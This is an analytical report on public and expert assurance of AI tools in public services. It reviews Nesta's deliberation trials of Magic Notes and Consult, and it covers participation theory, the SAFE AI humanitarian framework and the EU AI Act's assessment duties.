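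The council cites Beam's own figure of 98% for transcription accuracy. If this is the share of words transcribed correctly, an hour of conversation at 150 words a minute would contain about 180 wrong words. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" in an account of whether someone can wash or eat alone could affect their care. The council lists strong accents as a risk, so a figure for its own residents would be useful.

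Practice also varies from council to council. Some of Nesta's participants were reassured that recordings are deleted after 30 days, while others wanted councils to keep them longer as evidence. In Newcastle, Beam can keep the data for up to 120 days, and a national label cannot show residents there whether people would accept that.

### How precise the percentages are

In Antakya, the 92% figure represents 22 of 24 people. If Nesta had drawn them at random from the city, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 98%. Even 74% would be a large majority, so the result is evidence that many residents would welcome the tool, but it does not establish near-unanimous support. Nesta describes the group as diverse, not random, and people who distrust aid agencies or technology may have been less likely to come.

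The comparison between service users and the public is more fragile. Nesta reports no statistically significant difference between their answers. The observed gap in positive views of Magic Notes was 8 percentage points, and a simple 95% interval for it is

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.75 × 0.25/36) = 0.08 ± 0.16

The data are compatible with service users being anywhere from 24 points less positive than the public to 8 points more positive. With groups of this size, a simple test would need a true gap of about 25 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Nesta used a more elaborate statistical model, but any estimate based on 36 people would still be quite uncertain.

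Nesta was right to hold separate groups for service users and publish their results separately, because service users bear the consequences of a wrong note. They talked more than the public did about the tool's effects on people receiving care and about mistakes in the notes social workers already make by hand, which may favour the tool. One asked why nobody had invited service users to test it.

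For Consult, 45% thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 29% disagreed, a lead of 16 points for supporters. The 95% interval for that lead is roughly 2 to 30 points, so supporters probably outnumbered opponents, but by an uncertain margin.

All these intervals are too narrow, because people who have just spent three hours talking to each other do not give independent answers. One persuasive speaker can sway a whole group. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is group size and ρ measures how alike the answers within a group are. If ρ were 0.1, Consult's groups of eight would have a design effect of 1.7, and its 144 participants would provide as much information as about 85 people who had answered separately. The Antakya workshops averaged 12 people, so with the same ρ the 24 residents would count as about 11.

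The British samples also matched the population less closely than the phrase "broadly reflective of the UK public" suggests. Nesta held its in-person sessions in London, Manchester and Newcastle, and 25% of the Consult participants came from the North East of England, which has about 4% of the UK's population. Only 3% came from the South East, the most populous region. Nesta did not weight the results to correct for this imbalance, which matters if views on AI differ by region.

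The two samples also differed in how much they trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. Before their sessions, 46% of participants in the Magic Notes trial did, compared with 34% in the Consult trial. The Magic Notes participants were slightly more trusting before their sessions than the Consult participants were after theirs. Differences between the participants may therefore explain some of the gap between 83% approval for one tool and 60% for the other.

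### What a control group could have shown

Trust in the public sector's use of AI rose by 11 points in the Consult sessions and by 12 in the Magic Notes sessions. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness* reports that the rise for Consult was statistically significant, as were rises in comfort with AI in public services (12 points) and in the belief that it will benefit society (16 points). The sessions probably caused the rise, since outside events are unlikely to have changed so many minds in three and a half hours.

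Without a control group, nobody can say which part of Nesta's trial changed participants' views. The discussions may have helped people think the matter through, or the videos may have persuaded them before the discussions began. Some may have given more favourable answers because friendly organisers had paid them and asked for their opinion. Nesta could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to only watch the videos, to watch and discuss them, or to discuss an unrelated subject. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the change lasts.

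The fall in people's concern about risks is even harder to interpret. Early in the session, Nesta asked participants how worried they were about AI tools in general, and later how worried they were about the particular tool. In its reply to the report, Beam welcomed the lower figures as a reflection of its safeguards. But people may worry less about note-taking software than about "AI", which could bring to mind anything from deepfakes to weapons. They might have given the same answers without hearing about any safeguards.

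*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows the value of comparing different ways of taking notes. In it, 1,102 carers in England read a story about Alex, who becomes tearful while a social worker assesses what help Alex needs. Each carer read one of three versions, chosen at random. The social worker either typed the notes, corrected an AI summary of a recording, or used the AI summary without checking it. The carers then rated the fairness of the process in nine respects.

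Unchecked AI did much worse than typed notes in eight of the nine respects, which supports Nesta's participants' demand for human oversight. When the social worker checked the summary, AI was statistically indistinguishable from typed notes in six respects, including transparency and whether the social worker had enough information to decide fairly. But it still scored lower on privacy (3.38 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for typed notes), on treating Alex as a person and not just a case (3.49, compared with 3.85), and on collecting only the information needed.

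Nesta's participants also raised privacy, but its ratings cannot show that people consider checked AI notes worse for privacy than typed ones, because nobody rated the two side by side. The experiment did compare them, but carers read only a few paragraphs about an invented case, with no videos, questions or discussion, and only one in ten had had their own needs assessed. A future Nesta trial could combine the methods fairly cheaply by asking half of the groups to rate a description of the existing service and the other half to rate the AI tool.

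### Who supplied the evidence

Participants could weigh only the information in the videos. Nesta says the information about Magic Notes came mainly from tests by Beam's engineers and from surveys and interviews in more than 50 council pilots, in which people reported their own experience. In the discussions, participants gave particular weight to the finding that 93% of social workers in pilots valued the tool and wanted to keep it. "To me, if they see the benefit, that's the main thing," one participant said of the social workers. But social workers who value the time saved can still overlook mistakes in the summaries.

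Letting a developer correct factual errors in a script is reasonable, but no critic with equal knowledge of the tool had the same opportunity. Nesta could also have invited comments from a disability charity, a social workers' union or an engineer from outside the company. An independent test of even 100 recordings, with a range of accents, would have given participants a much better basis for judging the risk that worried them most.

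Nesta lists the project's funder, the Future of Life Institute, and the members of its advisory group. The group included one person from each of the developers, Beam and the Incubator for AI. There is no sign that either person altered the findings, and the reports contain plenty of criticism. Nesta calls the process "independent social assurance", but the people who judged the tools were more independent than the evidence they were given.

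Some accounts also misreported where figures came from. Beam's statement in Nesta's press release says that 86% of the public and people who access care expected Magic Notes to benefit social care, although the report gives that figure for the 101 members of the public. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) attributes it to "a separate survey", which a reader could easily take for independent support.

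### Asking before or after the decision

More than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes when Nesta held its sessions. Several groups said the discussion would have meant more before councils adopted the tool. Nesta included this criticism in its main findings and advised organisations to consult the public before they decide. It was too late for those councils to follow that advice, and it is harder to withdraw a tool once staff rely on it than to decide not to buy it.

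Newcastle's council, for example, had already run a pilot when it approved its assessment of the tool's data protection risks on 8 October 2025. That was three days after Nesta's last session and before the report came out in November. Several of the council's safeguards match what participants wanted, but it cannot have taken them from the report.

The sessions were better timed for Consult, because public concerns could still have affected the decision to expand it. The government had begun testing it on live consultations in February 2025, three months before the sessions, but had not made it generally available. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, Consult has since supported 38 consultations in 10 departments, and all central departments will have access from 2027, subject to further testing.

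### Whether the developers did what they accepted

Nesta says that both developers accepted all of the public's recommendations. Some were easy to accept, since five of the ten recommendations to developers asked them only to "explore" or "consider" something. It is therefore more useful to know what the developers did next.

Beam replied that it was already working on many of the recommendations. It said that service users had taken part in several councils' evaluations and that it was developing further training. It also described two features meant to encourage careful checking. One links each part of a summary to the original recording, and the other, which is new, spots topics missing from a report. The links should make summaries easier to check, but social workers can still skip the check. The new feature can reveal that a report omits someone's medication but not that it names the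 wrong drug. Much of this work began before the public made its recommendations, so they did not prompt it.

Outside evidence from early 2026 suggests that participants were right to worry. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports on a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which called current approaches to ethics and evaluation in this field "limited and light-touch". CARE (2026), a Christian charity, writes in its account of the research that some official records contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts. Parker (2026), writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice?*, says that the tools could give social workers more time with people but that poorly reviewed outputs could have serious consequences. These findings concern AI transcription in social work generally, so they do not establish how often Magic Notes makes such errors.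 Use of Magic Notes has grown, and Social Enterprise UK puts its users at 65,000 practitioners in over 200 organisations.

The Incubator for AI made more specific promises about Consult. It would work with academics on manipulation, including by thoroughly attacking the tool to find weaknesses. It would also keep testing alternative models, consider how to measure environmental impact and development costs, and test Consult extensively before wider use.

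The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test of Consult, a tool that assigns themes to consultation replies. For a consultation about disability benefits, 125 people reviewed 87,738 replies. Reviewers left Consult's choice of themes unchanged for 73% of replies, whereas two reviewers of the same reply agreed exactly 65% of the time. The tool performed equally well whether or not the person replying reported a disability.

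The first two figures do not establish the incubator's claim that Consult is at least as good as a human process, because reviewers saw Consult's themes before making their own choice. Two reviewers who separately correct the same themes will often agree with Consult more than with each other, even if Consult's themes are poor. For example, if each changes the themes for a different 20% of the replies, each agrees with Consult on 80% of replies, but they agree with each other on only 60%. In an earlier and smaller test, two policy advisers chose the themes themselves. DSIT, the UK's technology department, reports that they matched a supervisor's choices 70% to 73% of the time, compared with 62% for Consult.

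There is less public evidence on the concerns that worried participants most. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* page lists its publications up to June 2026, and none of the titles or summaries is about attacks on Consult, its environmental impact or its full running costs. The incubator told Nesta in its reply that analysing one recent consultation had cost less than £240 in model fees, but this excludes development, maintenance and staff. It may have investigated these concerns without publishing the results, but participants have no way of finding out.

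The label refers readers to DSIT's public record of Consult for the latest technical information. That record dates from 14 May 2025, before the sessions began, and shows no later update. It lists Consult as not yet deployed and GPT-4o as its model, and the risks it covers do not include manipulation or environmental cost. Ten departments have used Consult since then, and their officials could not tell from the record whether the tool is still the one that participants judged.

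Both developers have used the trials in their publicity. Beam published *How the UK public feels about social workers using Notes*, which uses the tool's new name, and the Incubator for AI mentions the label on Consult's product page. In its summary of the trial, the incubator reports "strong overall support" but does not mention manipulation, environmental cost or the 34% who were uncomfortable with the risks. Consult still had a waiting list in September 2026, according to the incubator's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, so the team has time to publish its work on those concerns before the wider release in 2027.

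## Ways of joining expert and lay findings

Test results, an account of the council's staffing and a list of tenants' fears cannot produce a decision until someone settles what each finding can change. In Nesta's trials, members of the public judged tools that experts had described to them. There are other ways to join expert and lay findings, and the debate about them predates AI assurance.

### Three theories from outside AI

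In 1996 the US National Research Council published *Understanding Risk*, edited by Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg. Government agencies then tended to have scientists estimate a risk before explaining it to the public. The council's committee objected that an estimate can be correct and still leave out what worries the people at risk. It wanted agencies to alternate between analysis (systematic methods such as measurement and modelling) and deliberation (discussion among officials, scientists and affected people). The participants decide what the analysts should study, then discuss the results, which may lead to new questions for the analysts. The committee thought that routine decisions might need little discussion.

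For the housing benefit chatbot, tenants might say they worry most about questions on a partner who stays overnight. An auditor might then find that the chatbot is right 97% of the time when the tenant gives the number of nights, but only 70% of the time when she writes "he stays sometimes". The tenants could then use this finding to discuss whether the chatbot should ask her a follow-up question or pass her to a member of staff.

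Harry Collins and Robert Evans considered who belongs in the technical part of such a discussion in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss it competently with those who do. People can gain either without a formal qualification. Collins and Evans drew on Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, north-west England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated their land. Government scientists tested a soil treatment by fencing sheep into plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would lose condition in pens and spoil the experiment, which the scientists later abandoned.

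Collins and Evans concluded that technical discussions should include people with relevant experience, but not everyone, and that all citizens have a claim to take part in the political decision. By this reasoning, a tenant who has reported irregular wages for ten years has expertise that the auditor needs. A tenant who applied last week may lack that expertise, but she has just as much right to object to the chatbot.

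Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which drew on American urban programmes, is more about power than knowledge. Its ladder has eight rungs. Arnstein did not count the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. She classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because officials could listen and then do as they liked. Citizens could change the outcome only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. An advisory panel whose findings officials may ignore is therefore placation, however well its members deliberate.

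The ladder is a good test of whether an invitation to take part is meaningful, but a worse guide to how much participation people want, because it implies that a higher rung is always better. Many tenants, for example, would rather have a working phone line than help run the council's software contracts.

### Which questions call for which kind of judgement

Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, distinguish domain experts, who have professional training, from experiential experts, who live with an issue or are close to someone who does. In their analogy, passengers should help define what makes an aeroplane comfortable but should not design its structure, and structural engineers should not define comfort.

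Interviews in Togo showed how much lay findings depend on the questions asked. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government used machine learning and mobile phone records to decide who would receive cash payments. Researchers first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. When they instead explained the data with pictures and stories, and asked how people would feel if a spouse, the village, the government or researchers could see it, villagers had a lot to say. Privacy specialists had worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could identify individuals from the data, whereas villagers worried about what relatives and neighbours might find out. Kahn and Kohli argue that a full account of privacy needs both sets of concerns.

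The council could divide its own questions in a similar way.

| Question about the chatbot | What it mainly calls for | Who can best answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it give a wrong answer about eligibility? | Measurement | An auditor who knows the benefit rules |
| What happens to a family that wrongly goes without benefit for a month? | Experience | Claimants and advice charities |
| Do tenants understand its answers well enough to act on them? | Experience, then measurement | Tenants, with a researcher to test what they understood |
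| How many wrong answers would be a fair price for a shorter wait? | A value judgement | Affected people and elected councillors |

People dispute this division for good reasons. Measurement involves value judgements, such as the choice between false positive rates and false discovery rates. In separate 2003 replies to Collins and Evans, Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne objected that deciding what counts as the technical question is a political act. If the council defines that question as whether the answers are correct, it excludes the tenant who is afraid to ask.

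People also make factual claims based on their experience, and some of these are wrong. Tenants believe that fraud investigators read the conversations, and the council can check whether they do. Even if the belief is false, it still stops people from using the service, and only tenants could have told the council about it.

The table is therefore a reasonable way to divide the work, but it should not be used to exclude anyone from the discussion. Kahn and Kohli leave open who should assign the questions. A sensible minimum would be to show affected people the list before the work begins and let them add questions or move them to another row.

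### Five ways to combine the findings

When experts brief a lay panel, as in Nesta's process, its members can reach an informed view of a tool that they could not have examined themselves. But whoever writes the briefing largely decides what the panel will think about. If the briefing does not mention that the supplier can replace the underlying model at any time, the panel is unlikely to ask for a right to refuse updates. A panel that can call its own witnesses, order a test and meet again to hear the result is more likely to discover what the briefing left out. Such a panel also costs more, and some members will not come back for the second meeting.

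Lay findings can instead become test cases for experts, as in WeAudit. For example, a tenant reports that the chatbot gave her a wrong answer about taking in a lodger. One report does not show how common the mistake is, so the auditor writes 200 variations of the question, and the chatbot gets 30 of them wrong. The error rate for such questions is about 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 20%. The software company can run the same 200 questions again after a repair.

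When an auditor turns lay findings into technical tests, a finding with no correct output to compare against, such as a fear of fraud investigators, tends to get dropped. A finding can also change in translation. A complaint that the chatbot talks down to people might become a search for rude words, which the chatbot would pass. The auditor should show the finished test to the person who raised the problem and list the findings she could not test, with the name of someone who has to respond to each.

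A council could also commission three separate reports and give them to one senior official. Because the assessors do not influence each other, agreement between them is stronger evidence, and the official can see where they disagree. But the official also decides how much weight each report gets, and can easily give more to a precise accuracy figure than to a few pages about fear. The reports may not concern the same system, if tenants saw a demonstration in January and the auditor tested the version released in March. The council can reduce these problems by specifying in advance which version will be assessed and requiring the official to reply in writing to the main findings of every report.

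Each assessment can instead be a gate, so that the chatbot goes ahead only if it passes all three. An excellent audit then can't make up for a council having nobody to monitor the chatbot. But good systems also fail more often. If each assessment wrongly rejects one good system in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the three gates together reject 27% of good systems (1 − 0.9³). The order of the assessments also matters. If the community assessment comes last, after the council has signed a contract and announced a launch date, the people running it will be under heavy pressure to approve the chatbot.

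The fifth approach puts all the evidence into one structured record. The most demanding version is an assurance case, a written argument that links claims to the evidence for them. Engineers have long written safety cases, a kind of assurance case, for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft. The council's main claim might be that the chatbot is fit to answer questions about housing benefit as long as staff decide every application. That claim would rest on three narrower ones: that the chatbot's answers are correct, supported by test results; that the council would notice and repair mistakes, supported by records of weekly checks; and that tenants can use the chatbot without harm or avoid it without penalty, supported by interviews.

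A reader can then see which claims a new finding weakens. The finding that some tenants are afraid to ask about a partner does not change the accuracy figures, but it undermines the claim that tenants can use the chatbot without harm. The council could remove the cause of this fear, perhaps by having an advice charity run the service and keep the conversation records. Or it could narrow the main claim by sending every question about who lives in the home to a phone adviser.

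Assurance cases are long, which makes them hard for most affected people to check. The people who write them may also set out to prove what they already believe, so an assurance case needs a reader whose job is to look for flaws in it. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work.

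### What an average can hide

Suppose the chatbot scores 0.9 in the technical audit, 0.4 in the organisational assessment and 0.7 in the community assessment. The average is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.67, so it passes if the council requires an average of 0.6. It fails under a minimum rule that requires every score to reach 0.5, because its organisational score is 0.4.

An average lets a high score make up for a very low one. With the other two scores unchanged, the organisational score could fall to 0.2 and the chatbot would still pass. Changing the weights helps less than one might expect. If the organisational score has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally, the weighted average is

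0.4*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

This falls below 0.6 only if *w* is more than one half, so the organisational assessment would change the outcome only if the council gave it more weight than the other two together. A geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores) penalises low scores more heavily, but here it is 0.63, so the chatbot still passes.

Strength in one area can sometimes make up for weakness in another. If the chatbot gets 4% of its answers wrong and staff correct half of these before anyone acts on them, tenants are about as well off as with a chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time. But a high accuracy score cannot make up for having nobody to update the benefit rates, because the score will be out of date when the rates change in April. The council could set a minimum for each assessment and allow trade-offs only above it.

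A minimum rule also gives odd results. A chatbot that scores 0.5 on all three measures passes, while one that scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.49 fails. The council can defend this only if 0.5 marks a real boundary, such as the point below which nobody would notice a serious mistake.

The three scores also have no common unit. The 0.9 might be the share of correct answers, the 0.4 the share of organisational checks the council passed (8 of 20), and the 0.7 the share of a panel who approved. If the assessor had been more lenient on two checks, the organisational score would have been 0.5 and the chatbot would have passed. The panel's score could also hide low approval among claimants. Suppose 18 of 20 ordinary residents approved, but only 3 of 10 claimants did. Overall approval is 21 out of 30, or 0.7, but among the people who depend on the benefit it is 0.3. A council that uses a minimum rule should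 apply it to claimants separately.

### Setting thresholds and recording dissent

Whoever sets the weights and thresholds can decide the outcome before the assessment begins. The supplier and the council's project team both want the chatbot to pass, so neither should set them alone. An auditor can say what error rate is achievable and how many test questions are needed to measure it, and claimants can say which errors would hurt them most. Councillors should then make the choice in public, because voters can remove them.

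They also need to know the present service's error rate. If phone advisers give wrong answers 5% of the time, an error threshold of 1% could rule out a chatbot that would be an improvement. But the comparison has to cover the same kinds of question, since people may phone about their most difficult problems.

When assessors and affected people disagree, the right response depends on what they disagree about. If an auditor says the chatbot handles lodgers correctly and tenants say it does not, they can agree on a test. If both agree that 2% of answers are wrong but only the auditor finds that acceptable, more testing will not help, and the councillors have to choose and give their reasons. If tenants do not believe the council's promise to keep conversations from fraud investigators, a contract that prevents the council from seeing the conversations will probably persuade more of them than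 a better argument would.

A useful record of dissent would include the objection in the objectors' own words, how many people held it, how the system affects them, and the decision-maker's reply. It should also include what evidence would reopen the question. A summary such as "some participants raised concerns about privacy" is almost useless to a later reader, who cannot tell whether two people mentioned privacy in passing or every claimant in the room refused to use the chatbot.

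### SAFE AI's stages and tiers

SAFE AI, the humanitarian framework that includes the readiness checklist, is the fullest current attempt to combine the three kinds of evidence. The latest version, 1.2, replaced version 1.1 in August 2026, according to CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page. The framework has three risk tiers, a central record called the Transparency Card, and four stages, each with a Decision Gate. *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) explains how these parts work in version 1.1.

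In the problem definition stage, an organisation states its problem in plain language without mentioning AI. Affected people help define it before anyone proposes AI as the answer, and the gate tests whether AI is the right tool. In the design stage, the organisation and the community agree on red lines, meaning things the system must never do, such as contacting children. The development stage covers contracts, building and testing. Community members test the system in their own languages and may notice a dropped "not" that the supplier's benchmarks would miss. If testing reveals a problem that nobody can fix, the gate can halt deployment even if the system passed the earlier gates.

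Reviews at the last gate continue for as long as the system is in use. After each one, the organisation decides whether to keep using the system as it is, adjust how staff work, refer a fault to the supplier, pause the system or withdraw it.

The risk tier determines how much of this an organisation has to do.

| Tier | Kind of use | Role of affected communities | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
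| 1, baseline | Internal, advisory and easy to reverse | Usually none, but staff consider indirect effects | 1 to 2 days |
| 2, enhanced | Shapes priorities or operations under human oversight | Some co-design, and a part in testing | 1 to 2 weeks |
| 3, high-risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Full co-design throughout | Varies |

Co-design here means that affected people share in decisions, rather than only being consulted. McElhinney and colleagues call consultation without real authority "participation washing", which is close to Arnstein's tokenism. They also want organisations to identify affected people who will not take part and to consider how to represent their interests. If the housing benefit chatbot were a humanitarian tool, it would belong in the highest tier, because people's access to help depends on the information it gives them.

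The boundary between the upper two tiers is not clear enough. Tier 2 requires only part of the co-design guidance and includes systems that influence targeting (the choice of who receives aid). Elsewhere, McElhinney and colleagues list targeting among the uses that need the full guidance. An agency that wanted to save time could justify choosing Tier 2 by pointing to a staff member who approves the system's recommendations. McElhinney and colleagues say organisations should choose the higher tier when in doubt, but this helps only if the agency admits it is in doubt.

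The estimate of one to two weeks for Tier 2 also looks optimistic. McElhinney and colleagues advise holding several workshops over time and paying participants, and do not accept a single consultation as co-design. Their fieldwork in December 2024 involved 193 people in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp and Kalobeyei settlement. They say it depended on relationships that a local organisation, FilmAid Kenya, had built over years. An agency without such relationships could hardly do even limited co-design in two weeks.

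### The Transparency Card

The Transparency Card records what an organisation decided, the evidence it used and who was responsible. Different teams complete its six sections, which cover the system's purpose, humanitarian context and risks, data and model, deployment, community role and accountability, and version history. The short card for Tier 1 should take less than an hour to complete. The full card, for the other tiers, requires much more information, including test results for the model and whether the contract gives a right to audit it.

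Organisations should publish the card's summary before the system goes live, so that people can object before it makes decisions about them. McElhinney and colleagues propose a good test of accessibility, which is whether a frontline worker could share the card with someone during an ordinary conversation. The purpose is to give people a right to know when automation affects decisions about them and to challenge the result. *SAFE AI Framework*, by McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, extends this right to people who never use the system, such as a refugee whose data passes through several agencies.

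The card brings all the evidence together but, unlike an assurance case, does not require an explanation of how each piece of evidence supports the decision. An organisation could report 95% accuracy in one section and community objections in another without explaining why the accuracy outweighed the objections.

Version 1.1 of the card allows up to 100 words on how affected people took part and what authority they had. That is enough to say that a workshop took place and that its members could request changes, but not to explain a serious disagreement. The card has other entries on participation and redress, but none specifically for dissent. An organisation could easily attach a statement by the objectors, and a future version should require one.

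### When a community may refuse a system

For a Tier 3 system, McElhinney and colleagues treat the absence of co-design as a reason not to deploy. Their conditions for real community authority include access to information about the system's performance and limits, a way to complain when the organisation breaks its commitments, and the power to require the system to pause or stop. The organisation must also say which decisions it is keeping for itself, and why. These powers go beyond those of an advisory panel and would amount to at least partnership on Arnstein's ladder.

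McElhinney and colleagues' framework does not settle who makes the final decision. At the final gate, it gives the accountable senior manager authority over every possible outcome, including whether to pause the system. If the community votes to stop the system and the manager disagrees, these provisions conflict. An organisation should resolve this in writing before it deploys anything, for example by agreeing that a community vote suspends the system until an outside body has reviewed the dispute.

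It would also have to define the community. In a camp with several language groups, a majority might reject a translation tool that a minority badly needs. A few recognised leaders might speak for people who have never met them. People who depend on an agency for food may be afraid to refuse anything it proposes, so their agreement is weak evidence of consent.

The case for a collective right of refusal is strongest when individuals cannot opt out. A tenant who dislikes a council's chatbot can phone instead, provided the phone line is open, so her objection need not stop others from using it. But when a model ranks households for food aid, each family's place depends on how the model scores everyone else. One family cannot leave the ranking without risking its food, so families can realistically refuse the model only as a group.

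Refusal can also harm people. If the old way of distributing aid is slower or less fair, some families will go without because the community rejected the model. The people voting should therefore know what will happen if they say no, and be able to reconsider. It would also be reasonable to let them accept a system for six months, or for some purposes only.

### What should reopen the assessment

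An assessment describes a system at one time and in one place. McElhinney and colleagues want organisations to reassess a system when the model, data or supplier changes, when someone uses the outputs for a new purpose, or when the setting becomes more dangerous. They also want reassessment after complaints, new kinds of failure or worsening performance, and when there is evidence that people are confused or distrustful, even if the technical measures remain within their limits. Without that last condition, an organisation could dismiss tenants' fears by pointing to a steady accuracy score.

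Busy or public-facing systems in the upper two tiers need a scheduled review at least every three months, and quieter Tier 1 systems need one every six months. Every month, staff should also read samples of each generative system's output, whatever its tier. A serious change requires an immediate review.

Repeating all three assessments after every update would be expensive and exhaust participants. It makes more sense to repeat only the parts that the update could affect.

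| Change | What to repeat first |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the underlying model | The technical tests, including the cases that tenants supplied |
| The council cuts the team that reads conversations | The organisational assessment |
| The chatbot begins to draft decisions on claims | All three, because people accepted a different use |
| Tenants stop asking about partners | Interviews with tenants, then a check on who can read the conversations |

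The last row needs careful interpretation, because fewer questions about partners could mean that tenants understand the rules better or that they are too afraid to ask. McElhinney and colleagues similarly say that an organisation that has recorded no incidents over a long period should ask whether its reporting works.

The organisation also has to know what level of performance was acceptable to notice when performance has worsened. SAFE AI therefore requires a written baseline before deployment, with the measures and threshold values that count as acceptable in that setting. Two agencies could still choose different values for the same tool, which would make their cards harder to compare.

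### The missing independent audit

SAFE AI states that its current phase is not assurance, because organisations still sign off and monitor their own systems. Even the oversight body that should approve deployment works for an organisation that may have donors waiting for results. The framework is also voluntary, so its "mandatory" co-design binds only organisations that choose to follow it.

Before the framework came out, McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argued in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that individual agencies' policies could not close the gap. Those policies lack an independent body to audit deployed systems against common standards, and the planned second phase is meant to provide one. Organisations in the Global South would pay nothing, and others would share the cost. The plan also includes a shared collection of Transparency Cards, so that an agency could see how a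 tool had performed elsewhere before adopting it.

This would make the auditors independent only if the organisations they examine did not fund them. In May 2026 the second phase still needed investment, and its planners were consulting donors. Donors may also want good news about projects they have funded, so the auditors would need protection from them too. On its page for version 1.2, CDAC Network still describes independent assurance as the next step.

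Evidence of SAFE AI in use is scarce. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI Checklist* was a trial version of one part of the framework, and organisations could comment on it until 31 October 2025. The work in Kakuma helped shape the framework, but McElhinney and colleagues describe it as a pilot of co-design, not a deployment of AI. There seems to be no published account yet of an organisation taking a system through all four stages, or of a community using its power to stop one. A completed card for a system that an organisation decided not to deploy would be especially informative, because it would show which evidence was strong enough to change the decision.

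## What laws and standards require

Unlike SAFE AI, which is voluntary, a law can bind reluctant organisations. But most laws and official guidance on AI assurance in Europe and the United States cover only part of what technical audits, organisational assessments and community input would show. They often require technical tests and some examination of the organisation, but usually let the deployer decide whether to consult the people affected.

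### The EU's conformity assessment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. If a Dutch city bought the housing benefit chatbot, the chatbot's status would depend on whether telling a tenant she probably qualifies counts as evaluating her eligibility. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers, sellers and users of high-risk AI for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which warns that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes.

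Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider (roughly, the developer) must complete a conformity assessment. This checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and covers the provider's quality management (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the system). The assessment therefore combines a technical audit with an organisational assessment, but the organisation it examines is the developer, so it would not reveal that nobody at the city was responsible for updating the benefit rates.

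Under the EU AI Act, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. For every category on the Act's high-risk list except biometrics, the prescribed procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A notified body is an outside assessor approved by a national authority. When one is involved, it examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure in that product's safety law, which may involve an outside assessor.

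Deployers have separate duties, such as assigning human oversight to competent people. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act and weakened a wider duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that providers and deployers must now take measures to support staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. An organisation could probably comply by documenting a training programme.

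The same amendments now let developers and deployers of any AI system use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test for bias when this is strictly necessary and other data will not do. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids passing the data to other parties or letting them see it. This protects the people in the data, but it appears to make the permission more useful to a company's own testers than to independent auditors. The amendments do not require anyone to test for bias.

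### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires deployers that are public bodies, or private companies providing public services, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty also covers deployers of AI for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance, but not deployers of systems for managing critical infrastructure.

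According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe:

- how the deployer will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they could suffer;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including its arrangements for governance and complaints.

The last two items cover part of an organisational assessment. Article 27 requires no new technical tests, because the deployer can rely on information from the provider. In similar cases, the deployer can also reuse an earlier rights assessment or one by the provider. This saves work, but an assessment written for one council may be wrong about another. FRA found that many people who develop, sell or use high-risk AI do not know how to assess its risks to rights systematically, which makes reuse more tempting.

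The deployer must send its results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database. The public can read these entries, except those on law enforcement, migration and border control. A bank that assesses its credit-scoring system does not have to publish a summary, so its customers may never see the findings.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not mention consulting anyone. Only the recitals, the non-binding explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, suggest it. Recital 96 says that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, "where appropriate". *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, by Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues, compared the recitals with the binding articles and found 12 recitals that proposed some form of participation, five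 of which went beyond informing people. The only article that explicitly suggests stakeholder participation is about voluntary codes of conduct.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act that would have required deployers, except small companies, to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible. It would also have given bodies such as equality agencies six weeks to respond. Negotiators left both requirements out of the final law.

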